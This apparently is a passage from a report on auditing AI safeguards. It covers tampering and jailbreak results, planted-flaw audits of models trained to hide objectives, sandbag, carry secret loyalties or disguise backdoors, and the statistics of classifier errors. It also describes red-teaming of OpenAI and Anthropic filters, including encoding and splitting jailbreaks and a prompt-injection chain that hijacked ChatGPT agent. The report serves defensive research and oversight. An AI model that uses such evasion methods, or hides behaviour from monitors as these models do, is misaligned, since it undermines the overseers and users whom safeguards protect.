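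An auditor can also learn little from a correct bound. In the biology experiment, a low T would have been reassuring, but among the best versions from each method, only one scored below 50% after tampering. That version, which was trained to resist tampering, stayed at 36% but could barely write fluent text. For the useful models, the auditor learns that the knowledge is still there but not whether a customer could reach it. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of tampering attacks and defences, measures a model's general ability as well as its harmfulness, which helps to expose defences that work only by ruining the model.

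Still, the high T for representation rerouting looks like a fair warning in hindsight. Prompt attacks had little effect on that model in early 2025, but that autumn Nasr and colleagues reported 100% success against Circuit Breakers, which uses the same technique. The comparison is loose, because Che and colleagues used the technique to remove biology knowledge, while Nasr and colleagues attacked it as a defence against harmful requests in general.

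Tampering can add information even when it gives no bound. Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under prompt attacks from four other test results. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four came from prompt attacks and 0.83 when some came from tampering. In a commercial product, though, these tests cover only the model's own refusals and missing knowledge. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't show whether a separate classifier would have blocked the answer.

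### Testing the auditors

When researchers plant a flaw in a model and auditors search for it blind, the researchers know that an audit that finds nothing has missed the flaw. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams different levels of access. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One failure among four teams is too little data to separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and luck.

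*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. The exercise used ten models and one team of auditors. It produced no detection rates, because a team that has learned the answers can't repeat the game blind. Several techniques that examine a model's internals looked promising only afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. According to the paper, this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

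Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the problem of repetition by using an AI auditor, which remembers nothing from one run to the next. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, so they could vary the access while keeping the auditor and the target the same.

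With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, and one meant to make models more honest lowered overall success to 22.3%.

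These results don't show that the weights are of little use to an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could turn up good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent underused the tools, mistook noise for a signal or failed to draw the right conclusion. A stronger auditor might have made better use of the same tools. Their "black-box" label also covers more access than is standard for commercial products, since someone using a chat website normally can't take the model out of its chat format.

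The flaws the agent found also depended on its tools. When it received transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it recognised models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, while it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. An audit that relies on one tool could miss a kind of flaw that is easy to find with another.

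*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave black-box auditing methods progressively more information about a planted loyalty. The methods failed to detect it at the first three levels of information. Detection improved only modestly when the researchers added the name of the party that the model favoured. Even when they also described the circumstances that triggered the loyalty, Petri's automatic scores didn't reliably distinguish the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model from an untrained one, although people who read the transcripts could see the difference. An auditor who relies on automatic scoring can therefore have all the relevant information, prompt the bad behaviour and still miss it.

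Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, report much better results on a far simpler kind of system. They trained eight models on stroke patients' records to predict death or disability, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only query the copies for predictions, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing only the smallest of the reversals. Its three runs on each copy always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 successes out of 24, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%.

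The auditor had two advantages that a tester of language models lacks. Each prediction depended on only 25 clinical variables, and the prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang also tried white-box access, but only in six runs on two networks without planted flaws, so those runs can't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws. Astra's summaries of those networks were about equally accurate in both conditions, explaining 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them.

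False alarms were the bigger problem. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. Nasr and colleagues had a related problem when they attacked language models, because some automated attempts earned high scores by exploiting the scoring program without beating the defence. They checked their successes by hand, and a safeguard audit that uses AI testers would need to do the same.

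*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) reports the planted-flaw experiment closest to safeguards. Liu and Zou trained language models to classify text and planted backdoors in them, which are hidden triggers that make the model assign a label the attacker chose. One task was recognising toxic comments, which is similar to what a moderation filter does. In the audit, the model is prompted for a short reason, which is then checked to see whether it draws on the words of the text. On toxic comments, fewer than 2% of the texts with a trigger both got the attacker's label and passed the audit.

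Liu and Zou then assumed an attacker who knew about the audit and trained a model that sorted news stories by topic to give plausible reasons along with its false labels. On that task, ordinary backdoors had evaded the audit between 1% and 50% of the time, depending on the type of trigger. The disguised ones evaded it 69% to 92% of the time, even when the audit was allowed more false alarms. A more elaborate audit reduced this to between 46% and 63%. The auditors had black-box access throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the training data would have exposed the disguised backdoors. It gives auditors a reason to be careful with a monitor model's written reasoning, which can look sound even when something else determined the verdict.

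### The value of each disclosure

None of these experiments measures what a particular disclosure adds on a production stack. The MELON test varied knowledge of the design, but on a research prototype. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the tools, but their targets had hidden habits and no misuse filters. UK AISI received all the disclosures together when it tested GPT-5.6 with grey-box access, so its results can't show which one helped.

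A direct experiment would assign comparable teams at random to attack the same frozen stack, some with a given item and some without it. It would need many teams. Suppose half the teams without the policy wording find a universal jailbreak, and 80% of the teams with it do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams in each group would have to be about

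n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.3² ≈ 39

where 0.65 is the average of the two success rates. Four items tested separately against a common baseline would take nearly 200 teams. If each team instead received a random half of the items, about 80 teams could be enough for all four, provided that one item doesn't change the value of another. Nasr and colleagues attracted more people than that to a public competition, but a developer can't hand its rules on biological weapons to hundreds of strangers.

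Giving the same team one more document each week would take fewer people, but the team would also improve with practice, and it couldn't forget a document to try again without it. AI attackers avoid both problems, and a developer could run hundreds of them against a copy of its own stack with different combinations of policy text, labels and monitor reasoning. The results would hold for those attackers but perhaps not for human experts. People broke scenarios that Nasr and colleagues' search could not, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did worse with some tools than with none.

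## Checking the published error rates of classifiers and refusals

Many developers publish error rates for their safeguards. An auditor can recompute these rates without inventing any attacks, given the test items, a label marking each one as harmful or harmless, and the safeguard's score or verdict for each. ChatGPT agent is a good worked example because OpenAI published figures for the model's own refusals and for both tiers of the biology filter.

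### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful items that a safeguard catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. ChatGPT agent's first-tier classifier only looks for biology, so in its case "harmful" becomes "about biology" in both definitions. OpenAI tested the layers on different material:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 87.9% of responses safe |
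| Model alone | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of responses safe |
| First-tier classifier | Text resembling real traffic | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Second-tier monitor | Jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, and borderline cases | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

Out of 1,000 harmful texts as hard to classify as those in its test, the monitor would catch 838 and miss 162. If the mix of harmful and harmless texts also matched the test, it would flag about 457 harmless ones.

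Recall and precision don't tell a biologist how often the monitor will block legitimate work. The false alarm rate f, which is the share of harmless items that get flagged, also depends on how many of the test items were harmful. If r is the recall, P the precision and π the harmful share of the test set, then

f = r × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

The monitor flagged 46% of the harmless test items if half of all the items were harmful, but 11% if only a fifth were. OpenAI's card doesn't give the share of harmful items, so an auditor would have to ask for the counts. The harmless items were mostly chosen to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary biology questions is probably much lower. To measure that rate, the auditor needs a sample of harmless traffic, preferably including questions from working virologists, which look most like the prohibited ones.

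Precision also falls when a filter moves from a test set to a live product, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter has a recall of 83.8% and a false alarm rate of 1%. About 12 out of every 13 flags would be wrong. A developer who bans accounts based on such flags needs people to review them.

### Labels and graders

The first-tier classifier's 96% recall measures its agreement with labels that OpenAI describes as synthetic, which presumably means that a program assigned them. If the program and the classifier both miss biology written in disguised language, the recall figure won't include those misses. Biology experts labelled every item in the monitor's test by hand and calibrated their judgements against one another. An auditor can check either set of labels by having other experts label a random sample without seeing the original labels.

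Grading the model's responses is harder, because a response can be safe without being a refusal. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe-completions", which help as far as the safety policy allows, often by staying general. ChatGPT agent could likewise pass by answering a dual-use question without usable detail. The grader, usually another language model, then has to decide how much detail is too much.

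Its mistakes can be large compared with the rate it is measuring. Let u be the true share of unsafe responses, m the share of unsafe responses that the grader passes, and k the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The published unsafe rate will be

u × (1 − m) + (1 − u) × k

For ChatGPT agent on the expert prompts, this rate was 12.1%. If the grader passed one unsafe response in five and made no other errors, the true rate was 15.1%. If it caught every unsafe response but wrongly marked 5% of the safe ones as unsafe, the true rate was 7.5%. To estimate m and k, experts have to read a sample of the responses that the grader passed as well as those it marked, because the marked responses include none of the misses.

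People also disagree about such judgements. In OpenAI's own testing of ChatGPT agent, 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs submitted 110 sets of conversations that they believed were unsafe and 69 that they thought were safe but worth reviewing. Of these 179 sets, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, so at least 94 that a specialist believed were unsafe did not. The red-teamers may have been too eager, and a conversation can contain something prohibited without scoring many points. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group. An auditor should read the disputed cases because they show what the company allows in practice.

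### Moving the threshold

OpenAI chose a threshold for the first-tier classifier, the score above which it flags a text, that gave a recall of at least 95% on the test traffic. An auditor with the raw scores can recompute recall and false alarms at every possible threshold, and might find that a recall of 99% would add few false alarms, or that it would send half of all traffic to the second tier. If OpenAI chose the threshold on the same data that it used to measure the published recall of 96.0%, that figure is probably slightly too high.

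Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, show how much a cut-off can change a result. They compared filters on nine public test sets using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × P × r / (P + r)

One of the filters, Qwen3Guard, can treat borderline text as harmful (the strict setting) or harmless (the loose setting). Changing the smallest version from strict to loose raised its F1 score on user requests from 74.0 to 80.7 but lowered its score on model responses from 79.2 to 78.0. On requests, the smallest version with the loose setting also beat the largest version with the strict setting, which scored 76.5. By comparison, the paper's new method improved on its predecessor by at most 1.8 points, averaged over three tasks. If two filters are compared at only one threshold each, the difference in their scores can therefore be due more to the thresholds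 than to the filters.

F1 also gives recall and precision equal weight. That suits few safeguards against weapons, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm that annoys a customer. ChatGPT agent's monitor has an F1 of 0.730, and a different threshold could raise that score while letting more dangerous text through.

### When the layers fail together

Harmful text reaches the user only if every layer fails on it. Suppose someone sends ChatGPT agent 1,000 prompts like those of the expert red-teamers. By the published figures, the model alone would answer 121 of them unsafely. The filter stops an answer only if the first tier recognises it as biology and the second tier recognises it as prohibited. If the two tiers and the model all fail independently of one another, the share of attempts that pass every layer is

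0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

or about 24 of the 1,000. If the filter misses exactly the answers that the model should have refused, all 121 get through. The same published figures are thus compatible with a failure rate of 2.4% or 12.1%, and even with zero, if the filter happens to catch everything that the model lets slip.

None of these figures estimates the rate for the real product, because they combine results from different test sets. The first tier's recall was measured on biology in general, which is easier to recognise than biology that an attacker has disguised. The monitor's recall was measured partly on jailbreaks that beat its predecessor, which may be harder to catch than most attacks. If prompts resembling real traffic replace the red-teamers' prompts, the independent figure falls to 0.6% and the upper limit to 3.1%. Separate error rates barely narrow down the rate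 for the whole stack, so an auditor has to test the layers together.

Even a moderate tendency to fail together makes a large difference. If a is the model's failure rate, b the filter's and ρ the correlation between their failures, the joint rate is

a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With a at 0.121, b at 0.196 and a correlation of 0.3, the joint rate is about 6%, more than double what it would be if the two were independent. Such a correlation would be unsurprising, since a disguise that makes a request look innocent to the model may also make it look innocent to the monitor. OpenAI tried to prevent this for Astra, as it did for GPT-5.6, by training refusals and classifiers separately, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't report the remaining correlation.

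FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which beat some layers of the safeguards but not all. FAR.AI also warned that the stack depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure, and OpenAI repeats this warning. If one component provides most of the protection, the number of other layers is a poor measure of the stack's strength.

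An auditor can measure the joint rate by having the filter record its verdicts without blocking anything. Each attack prompt then gets a verdict from every layer, including those it would not normally reach. The important quantity is the share of the model's unsafe answers that the filter also misses, and estimating it precisely takes many prompts. A thousand prompts would produce about 121 unsafe answers, and if the filter missed 24 of those, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 14% to 28%. OpenAI has done part of this for Astra by testing both filter tiers as one system, though on different material from what it used to test the model's refusals.

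### Who produced the refusal

When a product with several layers refuses a request, people often credit the filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured what share of refusals came from the filter. They placed WildGuard, a text-only filter, in front of two open models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and way of disguising the requests. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request, so they could count the filter's blocks by searching for that sentence. They then used a language model to count the refusals among the remaining answers, and divided the filter's blocks by all refusals to get its share.

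The share depended on what text the filter received:

| What the filter received | Filter's blocks per 100 | Model's refusals per 100 | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A deployed filter can meet the first two situations, and the attacker chooses between them. A deployed filter never receives the request that the attacker has hidden, so the third situation can occur only in tests, where it happens easily. Zhang and colleagues found that the published code of one defence, ECSO, stores the prompt in a single field, which can't distinguish the attacker's text from the benchmark's original request. When ECSO received only what the attacker had sent, its largest apparent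 reduction in attack success shrank from 63 percentage points to 3, which is small enough to be chance. Four other published test programs had the same gap in their code. An auditor who reviews a developer's results should therefore check the logs to see exactly what text the classifier received.

A system can stop most attacks even when its filter's share of the blocks is 0%. When 100 requests were sent as images, a text-only filter blocked none of them, but one of the two models refused 91. With a filter that could also read images, all 100 were stopped, 99 of them by the filter. Comparing only the totals, 91 and 100, would make the two filters look nearly equal. The other model answered such requests readily. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with the one that read images. The text-only filters contributed nothing with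 either model, but the first model's refusals hid this.

The model might have refused many of the blocked requests itself, so a share of 99% does not mean that the filter prevented 99% of the harm. Zhang and colleagues ran the models without the filter to measure the difference it made. An auditor who can switch off a product's classifiers can do the same.

Someone testing a commercial product from outside can't easily separate the filter's refusals from the model's own. Zhang and colleagues could do so because they had installed the filter themselves and knew its fixed sentence. They used open models for this experiment because a model behind a company's interface may have another filter that outsiders don't know about. In their tests of commercial models, they counted empty replies as refusals, so any replies that a vendor's hidden filter had emptied were counted with the model's own refusals.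 A label from the developer showing which layer stopped each request would have solved this problem, but testing more prompts wouldn't have.

### Astra's refusal rate

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. The system card gives 95% intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so chance can't explain the gap. The widths of these intervals suggest a test set of roughly 350 prompts.

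The prompt set favours the newer model because OpenAI instructed the attacker models that wrote it to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says that lower scores for those earlier models are to be expected. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on their own random 20% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts the first model fails on, that model scores 0% on them and the second scores 80%. Sol scored 59%, so OpenAI's selection was far less extreme than this, but the card doesn't give enough detail to correct for the effect. A fairer comparison would add an equal number of prompts written to jailbreak Astra and test both models on all the prompts.

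A model can also learn to resist only one attacker's style, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of Astra's training. The published rate combines the two halves. A combined refusal rate of 91.5%, for example, could mean 97% on the familiar attacker and 86% on the unfamiliar one, or 91.5% on both. An auditor should ask for the rate on the unfamiliar half, which is the better guide to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

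To verify the claim, an outsider would need the prompts, Astra's responses, the grading instructions and access to the same version of the model without its production filters. OpenAI tested the model alone, so repeating the experiment on the public product would measure the effect of the filters as well. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques produced no universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model refused only 59% of OpenAI's prompts. Differences between the tests help explain these results. FAR.AI tested the deployed safeguards with known techniques, and an attack counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI tested the model without those safeguards, using prompts built to beat its own models, and scored each prompt separately.

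The outsider would also need results on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber set, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims both safer handling of harmful requests and fewer needless refusals. That may be true on average, but in the system card's biology results, Astra's needless refusals were double those of GPT-5.6 Sol (2.2% against 1.1%), while its safe responses to severe requests rose to 99.8% from 94.3%. In SecureBio's outside test of the biology safeguards, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, and the share of harmless ones refused rose from 1% to 4.7%.

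A refusal rate per prompt is also a poor measure of how well a model resists someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of being refused, the chance that ten attempts would all be refused is only 41%. OpenAI tested this separately with attackers who adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, and the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. This result is stronger evidence about misuse by a persistent person than the 91.5% refusal rate.

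Astra's robustness did not automatically carry over to its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

### Saturated test sets

A fixed test set becomes saturated when models score so close to 100% that their scores no longer distinguish them. ChatGPT agent scored 100% on six of the eight categories in OpenAI's standard test of prohibited content, about the same as the older model o3. The two models differed clearly on a harder set of long conversations, where, for threatening harassment, ChatGPT agent gave safe responses 80.3% of the time and o3 67.2%. OpenAI said the old set no longer gave a useful signal and that it planned to stop publishing it.

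On a test of 350 prompts, a model that scores 98% has only three or four more failures than one that scores 99%. A tester would need about 2,300 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The difference can still matter, because the model that scores 99% fails half as often.

A model can also score high because it has learned the test. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known software flaws, OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data and built another version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. ExploitBench measures ability, but jailbreak sets, which test safeguards, have the same weakness. Developers patch the attacks they know about and test that the patches still work. These regression tests are necessary, but they show only that known attacks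 still fail. The adaptive attacks described earlier test for new weaknesses.

Replacing a saturated test set breaks the comparison with earlier years. OpenAI warns that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because the policies, graders and prompts have all changed. An auditor can restore the comparison by running the old model on the new set, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, if the old model is still available and the new prompts weren't written to make it fail. The auditor can also keep a private test set. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, so neither developer had built its models around the other's tests. A private set stays useful only while the developer can't train on it, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to read every prompt an auditor sends.

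## What full-knowledge tests of deployed systems found

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how government testers had attacked their safeguards with inside knowledge. The testers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by UK AISI the same day, confirms that both companies gave its testers in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. It refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings, so the public knows the results only from the developers' accounts.

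### OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI started attacking these safeguards in May 2025 and carried on through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers had:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- helpful-only models, with some of the guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
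- the chain of thought of the monitor models
- test set-ups in which OpenAI had switched off particular protections, including account bans

Testers can use the policy text to check which answers count as a breach. When an attempt fails, they can read the monitor's reasoning to see what led to detection and use that to plan the next attempt. A helpful-only model shows how good an answer an attacker could hope to get. With some protections switched off, testers can work on one layer at a time, and without bans they can fail hundreds of times from the same account.

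The team, which included biosecurity specialists and people who attack AI models professionally, looked for universal jailbreaks. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the team attacked again. The team and OpenAI staff met about once a week, and OpenAI built new test set-ups to follow up on particular results.

OpenAI reported in the ChatGPT agent system card that UK AISI had found seven universal attacks by launch, over four rounds of attack and repair. The early testing used the older model o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The two models belong to the same family, so the shared weakness could have been in the models, the safeguards or both. OpenAI patched all seven attacks.

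The September account covers a longer period and mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, but doesn't say how many of the seven attacks are among them. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, corrected how it enforced its policy, or trained its classifiers further. It also measured and improved its monitoring using a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated attacks.

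When UK AISI tested products end to end, it found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Even a perfect monitor can't catch text that never reaches it. An auditor who only recomputed the monitor's error rates would not notice the gap, and one who had its weights could miss it too. OpenAI claims in its system card that the filters cover all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, and a tester can check a claim like that only on the assembled product. OpenAI doesn't say which product had the faults, or whether any of them reached the public.

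### What the last rounds can tell us

OpenAI also reports UK AISI's view that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger by the end. Towards the end of the rapid rounds of testing and repair, finding a universal attack that evaded the whole stack took sophisticated techniques, and testers set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried the same thing, and that the user would eventually lose their account.

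This is good news for OpenAI, but it implies that the testers could still find universal attacks at a late stage with more effort. OpenAI doesn't say how many they found then or whether it had fixed all of those by the time it released GPT-5.

Nor did the testing show that a ban would come in time, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers. Suppose each flag gives OpenAI an independent chance q of closing the account before the next attempt. Someone whose attack takes n flags to develop then has a chance of

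(1 − q)ⁿ

of finishing it on that account. If q is 2%, an attack that takes 20 flags succeeds two times in three, while one that takes 200 flags succeeds less than 2% of the time. UK AISI could have counted n, and OpenAI could estimate q from its own records, but neither figure is public. OpenAI's enforcement test on red-team traffic is only weak evidence about q. Staff banned the testers after reviewing two days of traffic, so the bans don't show how many more attempts a tester could have made before losing the account.

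Real attackers would probably set off more flags than UK AISI did, because they can't read the monitor's reasoning and would make more failed attempts. But they can also open new accounts, which OpenAI expects them to do. Someone who gets a finished attack from another person also avoids the flags set off by developing it. The difficulty UK AISI reported protects best against the first discovery of an attack, and much less once the attack has spread.

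### Anthropic's redesign

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes versions ranging from an unprotected model to one with every safeguard in place. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences. They also used helpful-only models to score how harmful an answer was and to measure how capable the model remained.

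Anthropic showed the testers the classifiers' scores during testing. If a classifier blocks two attempts but gives one a much lower score, the tester knows which one to develop further, whereas a customer would see only two refusals. The testers also received the design of the safeguards, internal reports on them, and the content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers.

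The testers even got a list of weaknesses that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic argues that such documents let testers concentrate on promising areas instead of searching blindly. That is probably true, but a list of known weaknesses also steers them toward places the developer has already looked, and the most valuable discovery may be elsewhere.

The list could also help measure d, the chance that a team finds a flaw if one exists. A developer could withhold ten of its known weaknesses from the testers and count how many they rediscover. If they found seven, d would be about 70% for flaws of that kind, with a 95% interval from 35% to 93%. That interval is wide, but neither company has published even that much about its testers. Anthropic does not mention such an exercise in its post.

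The testers found several classes of weakness, and Anthropic's responses differed:

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Planted text that misled early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured the safeguards |
| Requests disguised with ciphers or substituted characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
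| Universal jailbreaks that split harmful material into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The restructuring is the most informative entry. Anthropic could have trained its classifiers to recognise that one encoding, but an attacker might then have switched to another. It decided instead that the design itself was at fault. A redesign takes much more work than a patch, and Anthropic would have had little reason to exaggerate a problem it could have patched, so the decision is fairly strong evidence that the testers had found something serious.

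Anthropic's post doesn't describe the new design or link the finding to the later classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues developed. Replacing a design also makes earlier tests less useful as evidence, because a team that spent months failing to break one part of the old safeguards has learned little about its replacement. Anthropic says it has kept giving the two institutes its latest systems, but doesn't report how the restructured safeguards performed against the people who had broken the old ones.

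In the last entry in the table, CAISI and UK AISI built a system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked well. This matters for how auditors treat partial successes, because an attack that gets past two of three layers, or works on a few requests out of ten, may be developed into a universal one.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found the three partial vulnerabilities described earlier. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed to resist biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. Forty hours, one person's working week, may be enough to rank products if each is tested the same way, but UK AISI worked on the same safeguards for months and produced universal attacks. In its account of the FAR.AI test, OpenAI doesn't mention giving the testers inside information, so the difference in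 results could come from time, access, skill or the version tested.

### A chain of flaws in ChatGPT agent

The attackers in these tests played users who wanted prohibited help. In July 2025, CAISI also looked for ways an outsider could make ChatGPT agent act against its user's interests. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released product.

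CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws, both conventional software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, they could under certain circumstances have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could then have impersonated the user on any other website where the user was logged in.

CAISI's team at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, because other parts of the product prevented it. The team then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. This attack got past the remaining protections, several of which were AI systems, and worked about half the time. CAISI had also used ChatGPT agent to help look for the flaws.

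OpenAI already knew that hijacking sometimes worked. In its own tests of the model without the surrounding protections, ChatGPT agent resisted 95% of the planted instructions in one set of browser scenarios, but only 67% of those that told it to fetch private data and send it out. CAISI connected this weakness with two ordinary software flaws. A team that knew only software security might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, as CAISI nearly did, and jailbreak specialists would probably not have found them.

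OpenAI doesn't say how many times CAISI ran the chain. If five of ten runs succeeded, the 95% interval for the true success rate would be 19% to 81%. The exact rate makes little difference to the danger, though. An attacker who tried the chain on five users would have a 97% chance of succeeding against at least one, if each attempt independently had a 50% chance of working.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. This is the fastest repair in any of these accounts, probably partly because of the type of flaw. A programmer can fix a software flaw and check that the fix works, whereas retraining a classifier takes longer, and the classifier may still miss a request disguised slightly differently. Fixing the software also breaks the attack chain but doesn't make the agent any harder to hijack. The one-day repair is therefore weak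 evidence of how quickly OpenAI can fix a universal jailbreak.

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

Astra's September 2026 system card describes jailbreak tests by OpenAI staff and four unnamed private organisations. Much of the internal testing used the model's chain of thought and OpenAI's safeguard policies. The outside testers used a testing interface that showed which stages of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They sent OpenAI the full record of each attack so that its staff could reproduce the attack.

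The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI judges how serious a jailbreak is first by how much prohibited help it makes the model give. If the model gives any, OpenAI measures how much worse it performs when jailbroken. For cyber attacks, OpenAI has the model write exploits for part of the ExploitBench test, then for all of it if the first result warrants it.

Setting thresholds is a sensible way to separate a useful jailbreak from one that yields a few careless sentences, but the card doesn't say what the thresholds are. Without them, the result could mean that nothing got through, or that some attacks got through but produced help too narrow or too poor to count. The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 lowered its accuracy but left it able to answer many questions. It's unclear whether an attack that lowered accuracy by a similar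 amount would have qualified as a jailbreak of Astra. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would settle such questions if it were public.

OpenAI's own teams had more success. Older cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no qualifying exploits, but searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI put mitigations in place. The card doesn't say whether any of these jailbreaks would have met the criteria OpenAI used for the outside teams.

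OpenAI doesn't give dates for this testing, which makes the result harder to interpret. If it found and fixed these jailbreaks before the private organisations began, they faced a stronger system. If the jailbreaks still worked during the outside tests, four expert teams missed them, and their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak would be weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI does say that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it isn't presenting the result as proof that Astra has none.

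The card's section on jailbreak testing names no government tester, whereas OpenAI had given UK AISI grey-box access to GPT-5.6. The card stresses that the private organisations have tested the developer's models across several launches and know its policies well. That familiarity should make them more efficient, but a team that has tested similar systems for years may also keep trying the same kinds of attack.

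SecureBio tested the biological safeguards with a fixed list of requests instead of searching for jailbreaks. Its refusal rate for Astra includes "soft" refusals, which are replies that didn't really answer the question, as judged by a panel of AI models. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that answers that aren't refused can differ a good deal in risk. An expert would have to grade the answers that got through to turn the refusal rate into a measure of danger.

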